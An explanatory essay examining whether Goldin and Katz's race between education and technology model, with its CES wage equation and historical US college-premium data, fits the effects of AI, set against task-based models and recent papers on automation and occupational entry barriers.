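# Whether Goldin and Katz's race between education and technology fits the effect of AI on the demand for skill

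## How the race model works and what it explained

The race between education and technology is an explanation of why pay gaps between more and less educated workers widen in some decades and narrow in others. New technology keeps raising employers' demand for educated workers, while schools and colleges keep adding to the supply. The pay gap widens when demand grows faster and narrows when supply does. The best-known version of the idea is in *The Race Between Education and Technology* (2008), a history of American schooling and wages across the twentieth century by the Harvard economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz. According to an IMF profile of Katz, they began their research in the early 1990s, when Goldin was working on the history of education and Katz, she recalls, was "obsessed with changes in the wage structure".

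Economists also call Goldin and Katz's race model the canonical model. In applying it, Goldin and Katz assume that demand for educated workers grows fairly steadily. Generative AI puts that assumption in doubt because it can write, program and analyse, which is much of what employers pay graduates to do.

The race model is mainly meant to explain the college wage premium, which is how much more college graduates earn than workers without a degree, usually those who stopped at high school. Economists measure the premium in log points, or hundredths of a natural logarithm. For small gaps, a log point is close to one percent, but for large gaps the percentage is higher than the number of log points. In 1979 the American premium was 40 log points, so graduates earned about 49 percent more.

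### From Tinbergen to Katz and Murphy

*Extending the Race between Education and Technology* (Autor, Goldin and Katz, 2020) traces the idea of the race to the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen and his article *Substitution of Graduate by Other Labour* (1974). Tinbergen argued that as technology grows more complex, demand for the highly educated rises faster than demand for everyone else, and inequality can fall only if education expands faster still. He projected both supply and demand to 1990 for the United States and the Netherlands and concluded that education would outpace demand. Haveman (1976) criticized Tinbergen's subsequent book on income distribution in detail in *A Review Article on Jan Tinbergen's Income Distribution*, and found its statistics unconvincing. In one set of regressions, the supply and demand variables had the expected sign less than twice as often as the wrong one. The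 forecast for the United States proved wrong, as the wage gap between the highly educated and everyone else widened for two decades from 1979.

The modern version of the model begins with Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*. They used 25 years of a large American household survey, with wage and employment records for about 1.4 million workers, to explain why the college premium rose in the 1960s, fell in the 1970s and rose sharply in the 1980s. Among workers in their first five years on the job, college graduates earned 1.61 times as much as high school graduates in 1969, 1.44 times as much in 1979 and 1.82 times as much in 1987. Katz and Murphy showed that demand for college graduates could have grown at much the same pace throughout, because their supply grew unusually fast in the 1970s and slowly in the 1980s. To explain the same pattern through demand alone,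 demand for graduates would have had to fall in the 1970s and then recover.

### The production function and the wage equation

Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, a talk to the central bankers' annual meeting at Jackson Hole, writes the model as a production function with two kinds of labour. Without the subscripts for the year, it reads:

Q = [α(a L_S)^ρ + (1 − α)(b L_U)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

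Q is the economy's total output, and L_S and L_U are the quantities of skilled and unskilled labour. In practice, "skilled" means college graduates plus half of those with some college, and "unskilled" means everyone else. The terms a and b represent the productivity that technology gives skilled and unskilled workers, respectively, so doubling a has the same effect on output as doubling the number of skilled workers. Katz describes α as an index of the share of work activities that goes to skilled labour. All of these can change from year to year, but ρ is fixed. It determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how readily employers replace one kind of worker with the other when relative wages change.

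To get from output to pay, the model assumes that employers pay each group its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of that labour. Differentiating Q with respect to L_S and L_U and dividing one result by the other gives the ratio of the two wages:

w_S / w_U = [α/(1 − α)] × (a/b)^ρ × (L_S/L_U)^(ρ − 1)

Since ρ − 1 equals −1/σ, taking logarithms turns this into

ln(w_S/w_U) = (1/σ) × [D − ln(L_S/L_U)]

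where D = σ ln[α/(1 − α)] + (σ − 1) ln(a/b). The left side is the college premium, ln(L_S/L_U) is the relative supply of skilled workers, and D is the relative demand for them. In changes from one year to the next, the growth of the premium equals demand growth minus supply growth, divided by σ.

In the formula for D, skill-biased technical change, meaning technical progress that favours educated workers, is a rise in α or in a/b. A rise in a/b increases D only if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, making graduates more productive would lower their relative pay, because the economy could not easily use the extra graduate work in place of the other kind. A technology could also lower D by letting less educated workers take over some of what graduates do, which would reduce α. The equation has no term for machines that do the work themselves, a gap that task-based models try to fill.

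### How large is the elasticity?

The model's quantitative results all depend on σ, and the published estimates of it agree only roughly. Katz and Murphy regressed the premium on relative supply and a linear time trend. Their coefficient on relative supply was −0.709, with a standard error of 0.15. This implies an elasticity of 1.41, with a range of about 1 to 2.4 within two standard errors. They were "somewhat skeptical" of an estimate from 25 yearly observations that were not independent of one another.

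A longer data series helped in estimating the elasticity of substitution. Goldin and Katz (2007), in the draft of the book's eighth chapter, *The Race between Education and Technology*, used data from 1915 to 2005. Their preferred estimate was 1.64, and another specification gave 1.84. Autor and colleagues extended the data to 2017 and got 1.62. They put the usual range in the literature at 1 to 2.5. Tinbergen had used a value of 1, at which a/b drops out of D.

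An elasticity near 1.6 means that a 10 percent increase in the relative supply of college graduates lowers their wage premium by about 6 percent, if relative demand doesn't change. But between high school graduates and workers who had not finished high school, Goldin and Katz found an elasticity of about 2 before 1950 and about 5 afterwards, as employers came to see the two groups as more alike.

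### A worked example

If σ is 1.6 and relative demand for graduates grows by 4 log points a year while relative supply grows by 2.4, the premium rises by (4 − 2.4)/1.6, or 1 log point a year. This is close to the actual rise in the United States in the 1980s and 1990s.

If demand growth drops to 1.6 log points a year and supply growth stays at 2.4, the premium changes by (1.6 − 2.4)/1.6, so it falls by half a log point a year. Relative demand for graduates is still growing, but too slowly to absorb the new graduates at the old relative wage. A falling premium therefore does not by itself show that demand is falling. With supply growing at 2.4 log points a year, the premium would have to fall by more than 1.5 log points a year to show that.

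### Demand as an inferred quantity

Surveys record wages and the number of workers with each level of schooling. No survey records relative demand. Katz and Murphy call it "unobservable" and recover it by turning the wage equation round:

D = ln(L_S/L_U) + σ ln(w_S/w_U)

D includes everything other than supply that moved the premium, so it covers technology but also foreign trade, union strength, the minimum wage and the prices of other inputs. The estimate of D also depends on the elasticity. Katz and Murphy computed D for elasticities of 0.5, 1.41 and 4, and each gave a different history of demand that fitted the same wages and quantities exactly. With the lowest elasticity, demand grew fairly steadily from 1963 to 1987. With the higher two, demand growth slowed in the 1970s and accelerated sharply in the 1980s.

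Used this way, the equation always fits, because D takes whatever value makes it fit. Data can contradict it only if someone specifies in advance how demand behaves. The standard assumption is that demand follows a smooth trend, so fluctuations in the premium must come from supply. Goldin and Katz found that with this assumption the model tracked the premium well over ninety years. Autor and colleagues also found a good fit, and their main regression accounts for about 95 percent of the premium's variation.

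Autor and colleagues, however, let the trend bend after 1959 and again after 1992. Converted into demand, their coefficients imply growth of about 1.6 log points a year up to 1959, 4.2 from then until 1992, and 2.7 afterwards. Researchers added these bends after looking at the data, and the second is a little awkward for a theory about technology, because it implies that demand for graduates grew more slowly just as computers and the internet spread through offices. Goldin and Katz suggested that graduates had become a more mixed group, with demand still growing fast for those with higher degrees or from selective colleges and weaker for the rest.

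Katz and Murphy looked outside the wage equation for signs that technology was behind the trend. Shifts of employment towards industries and occupations that use many graduates accounted for about a third of the demand growth the model implied. Most of the rest had to come from within sectors, where employers were hiring a larger share of graduates even as graduates became more expensive. That is hard to explain without some change in how firms produce things. In the slides for his Jackson Hole talk, also titled *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, Katz adds case studies of firms that invested in information technology, and natural experiments such as the spread of broadband in Norway. This is decent evidence that technology raised demand, but it does not establish how large the effect was. Autor and colleagues allow that some of the faster demand growth after 1979 could reflect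 weaker unions and less egalitarian pay norms.

### The record up to 2000

No figures on pay by schooling exist for most of the nineteenth century, so economists compare the wages of clerks, who typically needed a high school education, with those of production workers. Autor and colleagues used the wages of civilians hired at army forts, among other sources, and found that the gap grew from the 1820s to 1914. Factories and large firms needed more educated staff at a time when few young people could attend high school.

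That changed from about 1910 with the high school movement, a wave of local campaigns for free public secondary schools. Goldin and Katz estimate that the supply of high school graduates relative to other workers grew by 1.57 percent a year between 1890 and 1910, and by 4.49 percent a year over the next twenty years. The premium for white-collar work fell by 25.7 log points over those same twenty years.

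Paul Douglas, an economist who watched this happen, gave several reasons for it, including that office machines were taking the skill out of clerical work. Goldin and Katz reject this as a main cause because pay fell almost as much in white-collar occupations that new machinery had hardly touched. They also calculate that if demand had kept growing at its earlier pace, the extra supply alone would have cut the white-collar premium by 35.6 log points. The actual fall was smaller, so demand for high school graduates must have accelerated during the decades when their advantage was collapsing. As in the worked example, a shrinking premium doesn't prove that machines have replaced educated workers.

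Americans born in 1876 had an average of 7.3 years of schooling by age 30, and those born in 1951 had 13.2, a gain of nearly 0.8 years per decade. Growth then slowed. Between the cohorts born in 1951 and 1993, the average rose by only 1.13 years, or 0.27 per decade.

The college premium followed a matching path. Autor and colleagues give these figures, in log points per year, with demand inferred at an elasticity of 1.62:

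| Period | Implied relative demand | Relative supply | College premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–1939 | 1.66 | 2.57 | −0.56 |
| 1939–1959 | 1.80 | 2.63 | −0.51 |
| 1959–1979 | 3.63 | 3.51 | 0.07 |
| 1979–1999 | 4.21 | 2.28 | 1.19 |

Twenty-year averages make the model look better than it is, because they hide the 1940s. The premium fell so fast in that decade that, taken literally, the equation implies that relative demand for graduates shrank by about 0.7 log points a year, then grew by more than 4 a year in the 1950s. Goldin and Katz attribute the fall to wartime wage controls, strong industrial unions and a temporary boom in demand for production workers, rather than to a reversal in technology, and they add a term for 1949 that lowers the premium by 14 log points. They explain the late 1970s in a similar way, arguing that inflation-indexed union contracts held up the pay of workers without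 degrees. These explanations are plausible, but they come from outside the model, even for the 1940s, the only time it showed a clear fall in demand for graduates.

After 1980 the supply of graduates grew more slowly and the premium rose sharply. Immigration accounted for only about a tenth of the rise up to 2005, since immigrants included many graduates as well as many people with very little schooling. Goldin and Katz attributed the rise to the slower growth in supply rather than to technology. They calculated that if supply had kept growing as it did between 1960 and 1980, the premium would have fallen over the next 25 years.

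In his slides, Katz compares the years after 1980 with 1939–79 and attributes about three quarters of the turnaround to slower growth in supply and one quarter to faster growth in demand. Autor and colleagues, with data ending in 2017, had put the shares at 62 and 38 percent. Both splits average the surge of the 1980s and 1990s with the much quieter years that followed. If one uses the same published figures but compares only 1979–99 with 1939–79, faster growth in demand accounts for about 65 percent. If one compares 1979–99 with 1959–79 instead, slower growth in supply accounts for about 68 percent. The slowdown in schooling mattered in every comparison, but whether it mattered most depends on the choice of dates.

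## What task-based models say that the race model cannot

The race model treats demand for graduates as a trend. It doesn't describe what computers did in offices and factories to make graduates more valuable. Task-based models describe this by dividing work into tasks, such as checking an invoice or driving a van, and assigning each one to a graduate, another worker or a machine.

### Routine work and the shrinking middle

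Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, took up critics' complaint that the term skill-biased technical change "merely labels the correlation" between computers and the hiring of graduates. Their explanation starts from what computers could do. A task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules, as in bookkeeping or monitoring the temperature of a steel line. It is non-routine if people can do it but can't write down how. Their examples of non-routine tasks included driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque.

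Their model has two kinds of task and one kind of machine:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

R and N are routine and non-routine labour, C is computer capital, and β is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Because R and C are added together, a computer is a perfect substitute for routine labour, and routine work cannot pay more than it would cost to use a computer instead. As computers get cheaper, routine pay falls and firms use more routine input, increasingly from machines. This makes each hour of non-routine work more productive, so workers move into it if they can, and graduates have an advantage in doing it.

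To test this, they matched official job descriptions to census and survey data from 1960 to 1998. Routine work declined from the 1970s, and the decline was concentrated in the industries that computerized fastest. In the 1960s, before most firms had computers, the link between computerization and the shift away from routine work was small and statistically insignificant. The measured task shifts could explain 60 percent of the estimated growth in relative demand for graduates between 1970 and 1998. Nearly half of that effect came from changes within occupations that kept the same name.

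Many routine jobs, such as clerical and factory work, were in the middle of the pay scale. Higher-paid managers and professionals did mostly non-routine thinking, while lower-paid cleaners and carers did non-routine physical work that computers hardly affected. Employment therefore grew in high-paid and low-paid jobs and shrank in between, which economists call job polarization.

The race model has only two groups of workers and one wage gap, so it can show demand moving towards graduates or away from them, but not from the middle of the skill range to both ends. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor made this objection in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (2011) and proposed a model with three skill groups and a range of tasks ordered by complexity. When machines take over tasks in the middle of the range, middle-skilled workers are pushed into simpler or harder tasks, where they compete with the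 other two groups.

### Why real wages can fall

A second objection is that the race model does not easily explain a fall in real wages. If technology only makes workers more productive, as a rise in a or b does in the model, neither group's real wage should fall at the usual elasticities. When graduates become more productive, total output rises and everyone else's work becomes relatively scarce, which makes it more valuable. Yet the real wages of less educated Americans stagnated or fell over several decades. A defender of the race model can point to weaker unions or a lower minimum wage, but then technology no longer explains the losses.

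Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Unpacking Skill Bias*, also test the race model against productivity growth. With an elasticity of 1.4, only 29 percent (0.4/1.4) of any gain in graduates' relative productivity passes through to the premium. The rise in the premium between 1963 and 1987 would therefore have required graduates' productivity to grow by 11.3 percent a year. This implies growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined) of at least 1.9 percent a year. Actual growth was 1.2 percent.

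Their alternative keeps the race model's wage equation and adds a term. In the notation used earlier, with Δ for a change over time:

Δ ln(w_S/w_U) = −(1/σ) Δ ln(L_S/L_U) + [(σ − 1)/σ] Δ ln(a/b) + (1/λ) Δ ln(Γ_S/Γ_U)

Γ_S and Γ_U represent the range of tasks that skilled and unskilled workers perform, and λ measures how readily one task substitutes for another. The last term captures both displacement, the transfer of tasks from workers to machines, and the creation of new tasks, which can favour either group. Displacement can move relative wages a lot even if the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker, so large changes in pay no longer require large productivity gains. If automation cut the cost of the affected tasks by 30 percent, it could account for the rise in the premium between 1963 and 1987 with productivity growth of only 0.54 percent a year.

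In 2022 Acemoglu and Restrepo extended this framework to many groups of workers and used it to study American wages. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, updated the analysis with 500 groups defined by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the United States. Between 1980 and 2016, if a group lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, its relative wage fell by 12 percent and its hours per person fell by 8.2 percent. If a group gained 10 percent in new tasks, its relative wage rose by 8.5 percent. Automation and new tasks together account for 67 to 84 percent of the changes in wages between groups. The paper's proxies for technology that simply makes skilled workers more productive account for a few percent at most.

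These regressions compare groups with one another, so they leave out how automation affected everyone's wages by raising output. They also leave out what Acemoglu and colleagues call ripple effects, in which displaced workers compete for other groups' tasks. The chapter estimates both separately with a fuller model.

### A worked example with machines

In the task framework, machines can displace more educated workers as well as less educated ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo noted in 2020 that AI might take over skilled tasks and so lower the skill premium, as spinning and weaving machines did when they replaced skilled artisans during the industrial revolution.

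Suppose each group's total pay equals its share of tasks times output, and the number of workers doesn't change. Graduates do 50 percent of tasks, other workers 40 percent and machines 10 percent. AI then takes over 5 percentage points of the graduates' share, and output rises from 100 to 103.

| | Share of tasks before | Share after | Income before | Income after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
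| Graduates | 50% | 45% | 50 | 46.35 | −7.3% |
| Other workers | 40% | 40% | 40 | 41.20 | +3.0% |
| Machines | 10% | 15% | 10 | 15.45 | +54.5% |

In this invented example, graduates lose a tenth of their tasks. The ratio of their wages to other wages also falls by a tenth, which takes 10.5 log points off the premium. Output would have to rise by 11 percent for graduates to keep their old pay. The relative loss is plausible in size, because Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that losing a tenth of tasks goes with a 12 percent fall in relative wages.

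The race model, applied to the same economy with an elasticity of 1.6, would show only that relative demand for graduates had fallen by about 17 log points. The result would be the same whether graduates' work had gone to machines, to other workers or abroad.

### Does a changing share explain the fall?

A reasonable reply is that Katz's production function already contains α, skilled labour's share of work activities, and α can fall. In the example, graduates' share of all labour income falls from 50/90 to 45/85, or from 55.6 to 52.9 percent. With those two figures as α and an elasticity of 1, the function gives exactly the same fall in the premium.

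However, it gets the level of wages wrong. In that function all output goes to the two groups of workers, and their combined income in the example drops from 90 to 87.55. The function can therefore match their wages only if output falls by 2.7 percent, but output rose by 3 percent. Adding machines as a third input, with a share that rises from 10 to 15 percent, solves the problem, but the result is a condensed task model.

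The changing share, α, explains the premium only if economists measure the loss of tasks without using the premium, and then use that measurement to predict the premium. If they instead choose α each year to fit the premium, α is just a label for its changes, as D was.

In their 2020 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo measured displacement in 44 American industries as the fall in labour's share of value added that changes in wages and capital costs do not explain. This measure is still a residual, but it does not come from graduates' pay. Between 1987 and 2016, 10 percent more displacement in an industry went with an 8 percent rise in its relative demand for college workers. Displacement alone explained about 30 percent of the variation across industries.

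The result for the whole economy is more modest. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that displacement within industries could account for up to 0.44 percentage points of the 2.4 percent annual growth in relative demand for graduates, or less than a fifth. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 67 to 84 percent in the later chapter, which covers wage differences among 500 groups and includes new tasks. Task models have still passed a test that can't be applied to a freely chosen α, but much of the trend in demand for graduates may need another explanation.

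### Why AI reaches other kinds of work

In 2003 Autor, Levy and Murnane could set aside pattern-recognition software, including neural networks, because it had played little part in the computer revolution. That software is now central to the subject. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson argue that modern AI is distinctive because it learns from examples, so nobody has to write down the rules. They cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. This limited earlier software, since programmers couldn't code rules that nobody could state. A system that infers the rules from text, images or code can get past this limit, and the line between routine and non-routine tasks then no longer separates what machines can do from what they can't.

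The Brookings podcast *What jobs will be most affected by AI?* (Eberly, Kinder and colleagues, 2025) discusses a study by Dimitris Papanikolaou, Lawrence Schmidt and two co-authors. The researchers used language models to compare the text of patents, which go back to 1850, with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. Their results suggest that over the past century, new technology mostly affected occupations with less education, lower pay and fewer women. When they applied the same model to AI, the pattern reversed, with more educated, better-paid and more female occupations the most affected.

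In their framework, technology always substitutes for something workers do, but its historical effects look the same as those of skill-biased technical change. Traces of this pattern go back to the early 1900s. Educated workers gained because machines took over only some of their tasks and freed time for the rest. The steady growth in demand for skill in the race model may therefore have depended on which tasks machines happened to take over, and it is not guaranteed to continue.

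Exposure to AI doesn't mean that demand for an occupation will fall. The researchers also measure how concentrated that exposure is among a job's tasks. A professor who uses AI to correct prose has more time for research, but a call-centre worker may face a system that does nearly the whole job. Papanikolaou stresses that the method only compares occupations with one another and reveals very little about total employment.

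### Easy tasks and expert tasks

Autor and Thompson think even the number of tasks lost is not enough to predict pay. They compare accounting clerks and inventory clerks, two occupations full of routine work that computers took over. Over about four decades, accounting clerks' wages rose 39 percent while their employment fell 32 percent. Inventory clerks' wages fell 13 percent while their employment grew 175 percent.

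Their explanation is that software removed different parts of the two jobs. Accounting clerks lost filing and simple arithmetic and kept the difficult reconciliations, so fewer people could do the remaining work. Inventory clerks lost the tracking and price calculations and kept the counting and stocking, which many more people could do. Thompson gives the example of taxi drivers in a Goldman Sachs podcast recorded in June 2026. Satellite navigation removed the most expert part of their job, knowing the streets, so wages fell and the number of drivers grew.

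Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. They treated a task as more expert if its description used rarer, more specialized words. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 percent, and employment tended to fall. Rare vocabulary is an indirect measure of skill. The better evidence is that pay and employment tended to move in opposite directions, because a simple fall in demand would reduce both.

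AI could therefore help some workers in a profession and hurt others. Autor and Thompson expect senior software engineers to gain as AI takes over routine coding, and junior engineers, for whom that coding was the expert part of the job, to earn less. They also suggest that diagnostic systems could lower doctors' wages and raise those of nurse practitioners, if regulators let the nurses do more.

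### More supply without more schooling

In the nurse practitioners' case, AI increases the supply of people who can do a graduate's or specialist's work, without anyone spending another year in education. The race model measures supply by qualifications, so it would leave these newcomers out. If their competition lowered graduates' pay, the wage equation would show a fall in demand for graduates, even though employers wanted as much of the work as before.

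Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, build a model around this possibility and present it as an extension of Goldin and Katz's race. In the model, AI affects both sides of the race by raising productivity in an occupation and lowering the expertise needed to enter it. They had language models rate the expertise required for 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations, with and without AI assistance, and estimated how many more workers would qualify for each job.

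Their basic version has three distinct zones:

- In low-wage jobs, AI adds little to productivity, but pay rises because some workers leave for better jobs.
- In the upper middle, productivity gains are large, but newcomers compete some of them away.
- At the top, pay rises sharply because few workers are close to qualifying, even with AI's help.

On balance, wage inequality between occupations increases. A second version accounts for how long it takes to retrain from one particular occupation to another. In that version, lower entry barriers by themselves reduce inequality between occupations by about 9 percent in the long run, and about 80 percent of that reduction occurs within nine years.

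Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, project a more equal outcome. They use the work histories of Americans in a long-running survey to estimate how five kinds of skill affect pay and how people acquire them on the job. They then model AI as speeding up tasks for workers, automating tasks, and simplifying tasks so that less skilled people can do them. In their scenario of moderate AI progress, the ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage falls by 24 percent and average wages rise by 28 percent. Simplification accounts for most of the fall in inequality, while the other two effects account for most of the wage growth.

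These results assume that everyone adopts AI, but less skilled workers have so far been slower to adopt it. When Althoff and Reichardt include the cost of adoption, the wage ratio falls by 15 percent and average wages rise by only 0.3 percent. This one assumption changes the results so much that the forecast of higher average wages is much less secure than the forecast of lower inequality.

The two papers disagree about the net effect on inequality mainly because of productivity. Hosseini and Lichtinger find that productivity gains rise with expertise and outweigh the effect of easier entry. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, faster work and automation hardly change relative wages, so the net effect depends on simplification. Both papers rely on language models to judge how AI changes a task, and Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that such judgments are hard to validate. Althoff and Reichardt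 find that the return to skills falls, most of all for verbal skills. When they match skills to college subjects, law, political science and philosophy lose value, while engineering and architecture gain. Neither paper's headline figure is a forecast of the college premium.

### Where Autor and Acemoglu differ

Autor and Acemoglu helped develop the task approach together, and neither expects mass unemployment by 2030. Autor and Thompson are "highly confident" that most adults in 2030 will work in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less certain about 2040 and 2050. In the Goldman Sachs podcast, Acemoglu predicts net job losses of less than 2 to 4 percent within five years.

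They differ more about who will lose. Acemoglu still sees routine office work as the most vulnerable, and estimates that customer service and back-office jobs employ eight or nine million Americans. These workers are not highly paid, so he expects inequality in labour income to rise. He says it could fall if AI replaced well-paid managers instead, but he thinks this unlikely, partly because they would find other jobs and push the losses down to the workers below them.

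Autor and Thompson describe two ways AI could affect inequality, and they expect some of both. AI could make a few people's expertise more valuable and most people's less so, or it could open medicine, law and software to workers whom training requirements now keep out. They think the balance depends partly on the choices of firms and governments, including who may legally do the work.

Task-based models also differ from the race model on new work. Autor and Thompson think AI will surely create demand for new kinds of expertise, but perhaps too slowly or in forms that displaced workers can't use. At a June 2026 panel reported in MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*, Autor rejected the idea that human judgment and know-how will lose all economic value. Acemoglu replied that no economic law makes new jobs match the ones that disappear. He thinks job creation has mostly fallen short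 since the late 1970s, and he expects larger losses over the next 10 to 15 years if companies keep investing too little in AI that complements workers.

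## How Goldin and Katz have amended the model, and how others cite it

Goldin and Katz made their main revision of the race model in a 2020 paper with David Autor, a leading author of the task-based approach. The three say the model explains the twentieth century very well but "needs to be augmented" to explain two later changes. Relative demand for graduates seems to have grown more slowly, and the returns to education have undergone what the paper calls "convexification".

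### Rising returns at the top

If every year of schooling raised pay by the same percentage, a graph of log wages against years of schooling would be a straight line. Convexification means the line has steepened at the upper end, because the rewards for the highest levels of education have risen fastest. In the Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion*, a transcript of the questions after his 2025 Jackson Hole talk, Katz says that the return to postgraduate training is what has really gone up this century.

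A model that treats all graduates as one group can miss this. Suppose a third of graduates have a postgraduate degree. If their premium rises by 6 log points while other graduates' premium falls by 3, the average graduate premium doesn't change.

Katz also divides the supply of graduates into two groups. Elite state universities and private colleges have about as many places as they did 30 or 40 years ago, while less selective colleges have expanded a lot. Wages for the lowest-paid graduates have begun to fall, but students who only just get into a state research university still earn a very high return. Some of the apparent slowdown in demand in the wage equation may therefore come from counting all degrees alike. Katz doesn't think this explains all of it, since he also sees some drop in demand in the middle.

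Pay gaps between education levels also account for less of the rise in wage inequality than they used to. Autor and colleagues attribute 75 percent of the rise in American wage inequality between 1980 and 2000 to these gaps, but 38 percent of the rise between 2000 and 2017. In his Jackson Hole paper, Katz extends the second period to 2023 and gets 33 percent. According to Katz's slides, the other major component since 1980 is growing inequality among graduates, including the rise of the top 1 percent. Even a race model that predicted the college premium perfectly would leave about two thirds of the rise since 2000 unexplained.

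### A premium the model did not predict

The model has not predicted the premium well either. Katz reports that the premium has been flat since 2015, while Goldin and Katz's equation, updated to 2023, predicts a higher one. The gap is widest after the pandemic. Katz's slide lists four possible reasons for the recent divergence, each followed by a question mark: remote work among graduates, AI, tight labour markets and inflation. AI can't explain why the plateau began, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022, about seven years later.

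Francis (2026), in *Specification Searching in the Race between Education and Technology*, argues that the problem is older than Katz's paper suggests. In 2008 Autor, Katz and Melissa Kearney noticed that Katz and Murphy's original equation, fitted to the years 1963 to 1987, predicted too high a premium after 1992. They therefore let the demand trend slow from 1992, and Goldin and Katz used the same break in their book. Francis fitted the book's preferred equation to data up to 2005 and found that it predicted a surge in the premium from 2006 to 2023, when the actual premium hardly moved.

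Francis's result is very poor by R², the usual measure of fit. It scores −43.7, and anything below zero is worse than guessing the period's own average. That figure exaggerates the failure, because the premium was so flat that its average was an almost perfect guess, and nobody in 2005 could have known that average. Still, the original equation and its amended version both erred in the same direction, which is hard to attribute to bad luck.

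Francis also calculates that relative supply accounts for only about 15 percent of the premium's variation in the book's equation, while the time trend and its breaks account for about 80 percent. A large role for demand is consistent with the theory, since demand is half of it. But Goldin and Katz write that the skill bias of technology changed little across the century, which is hard to reconcile with the break in their own equation, where demand growth jumps after 1959.

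Francis's broadest result is that yearly changes in supply had no significant effect on yearly changes in the premium between 1963 and 2023. This is weaker evidence than it looks because supply changes slowly and yearly wage figures are noisy, so the test could easily miss a real effect that builds up over decades. In most of his tests for a long-run link, Francis found none either, but he acknowledges that these tests have little power to detect one.

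Canada offers some support for the model. Katz told the central bankers at Jackson Hole that technology and demand changed in similar ways in Canada and the United States, but Canada kept expanding access to college and inequality did not grow as much there. He sees a similar pattern across other rich countries in the 1980s, 1990s and 2000s. The countries also differ in ways other than access to college, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of supply, but it tests the model on data that Goldin and Katz did not use to choose their breaks.

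Bengali, Valletta and Zhao agree that the model described the college wage premium accurately into the 1990s and overpredicted it afterwards, and they extend the model to find out whether supply or demand was responsible. The Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium* reports that the growing supply of graduates pushed the premium down by about as much in the 1980s, when the premium was rising, as in the 2010s, when it was stagnant. Faster growth in supply therefore doesn't explain the plateau. The article attributes it to employers now finding it easier to substitute workers with and without degrees for one another. In the wage equation, this is a rise in σ, which the race model keeps fixed. AI that helps people without degrees do graduate work could raise σ further.

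### How Katz applies the model to AI

Katz still considers the race model relevant, but he wants to change it to account for AI, remote work and the way occupations bundle tasks, an idea from the task-based models. Remote work matters because it has persisted for about 40 percent of college-educated workers but fewer than 10 percent of high school graduates. Katz doesn't explain the link to pay in his slides. College graduates may accept slower pay growth in exchange for working at home, which would lower the measured college premium without any fall in demand for their work. Katz also worries that remote work deprives younger staff of mentoring.

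Katz's slides describe the history of demand more as a series of changes in the skills employers wanted than as a steady trend. Factories made artisans' skills less valuable and raised demand for what he calls mass expertise, the kind a high school could teach. Computers then moved demand towards elite expertise, usually acquired at college or beyond. For AI, he only asks which expertise will lose value, which will gain value and what new expertise employers will want.

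He had already sketched two possible answers in the IMF profile of December 2023. AI might help people already in advanced, well-paid professions, which would widen inequality. Or it might "substitute for elite expertise, making it less scarce", and so help middle-skilled workers catch up with elite professionals. The first scenario is the familiar one in the race model, where technology raises relative demand for graduates, while the second would lower that demand.

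Katz cites early experiments with AI in professional writing, customer support, programming and taxi driving in which novices and less skilled workers gained most. The findings fit his second scenario, but the experiments mainly compare people within one line of work. Novice and senior programmers are often both graduates, so the gap between them can shrink without changing the college premium.

At Jackson Hole, the economist Chad Jones asked Katz what would happen if AI improved as much over the next ten years as it had over the last ten. Katz answered that he worries less about very productive AI, which would create new jobs and industries, than about what Acemoglu and Restrepo call so-so automation, where a machine is just slightly better or cheaper than the workers it replaces. Many people then lose their work, and the economy gains little. His example of the better case is driverless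 long-haul trucks, which would eliminate drivers' jobs but also increase trade between regions, and so the need for short-haul drivers. He called the net effect on work "still open".

This answer is about total demand for labour and doesn't settle the relative demand for skill. Highly productive AI could create plenty of jobs and still reduce the wage premium for a degree.

### Goldin on AI

The views above are Katz's. Goldin does not appear to have publicly discussed how the race applies to AI. Her list of appearances up to August 2025, Harvard's *Interviews, Videos, and in the News*, includes many on fertility, women's careers and the gender pay gap, but none described as being about AI.

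It is easy to read too much into the few remarks Goldin has made that might seem to bear on AI. She told a podcast in 2024, "I do not predict the future," according to TIME's *Nobel Prize-Winning Economist Claudia Goldin*, but she was talking about advice for women who want both a career and a family. Her paper for the 2025 Jackson Hole meeting, *The Downside of Fertility*, was about falling birth rates. Two people in the audience raised AI, and one asked whether it could make up for a smaller population in producing ideas. According to the Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion* of that session, Goldin replied that she had used "AI" in her 2021 book to mean artificial insemination.

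When an interviewer for Charter (2026), a publication about work, brought up AI transforming jobs in March, Goldin answered that "one of my best friends is ChatGPT". ChatGPT finds the legal cases and government records she needs for a book, and she then reads the originals herself. In the past she would have asked three undergraduates in a library which case to look up. In this small example, AI does work that students used to do and the expert still checks the sources, but Goldin drew no conclusion from it about demand for graduates.

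### What others take from the book

Goldin and Katz warned in their book that inequality would probably keep growing unless educational attainment rose quickly. The National Academies take a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025). In the chapter on education, they cite the book and the 2020 paper on how schooling contributed to growth and shared prosperity, and on the harm done when its progress slowed. They then consider how AI could help more people learn. Human tutoring raises results by about 0.37 standard deviations but is expensive, and AI tutors might provide some of the same benefit at much lower cost. The National Academies say this depends on investment in internet access, teacher training and testing, and warn that richer schools could otherwise benefit most.

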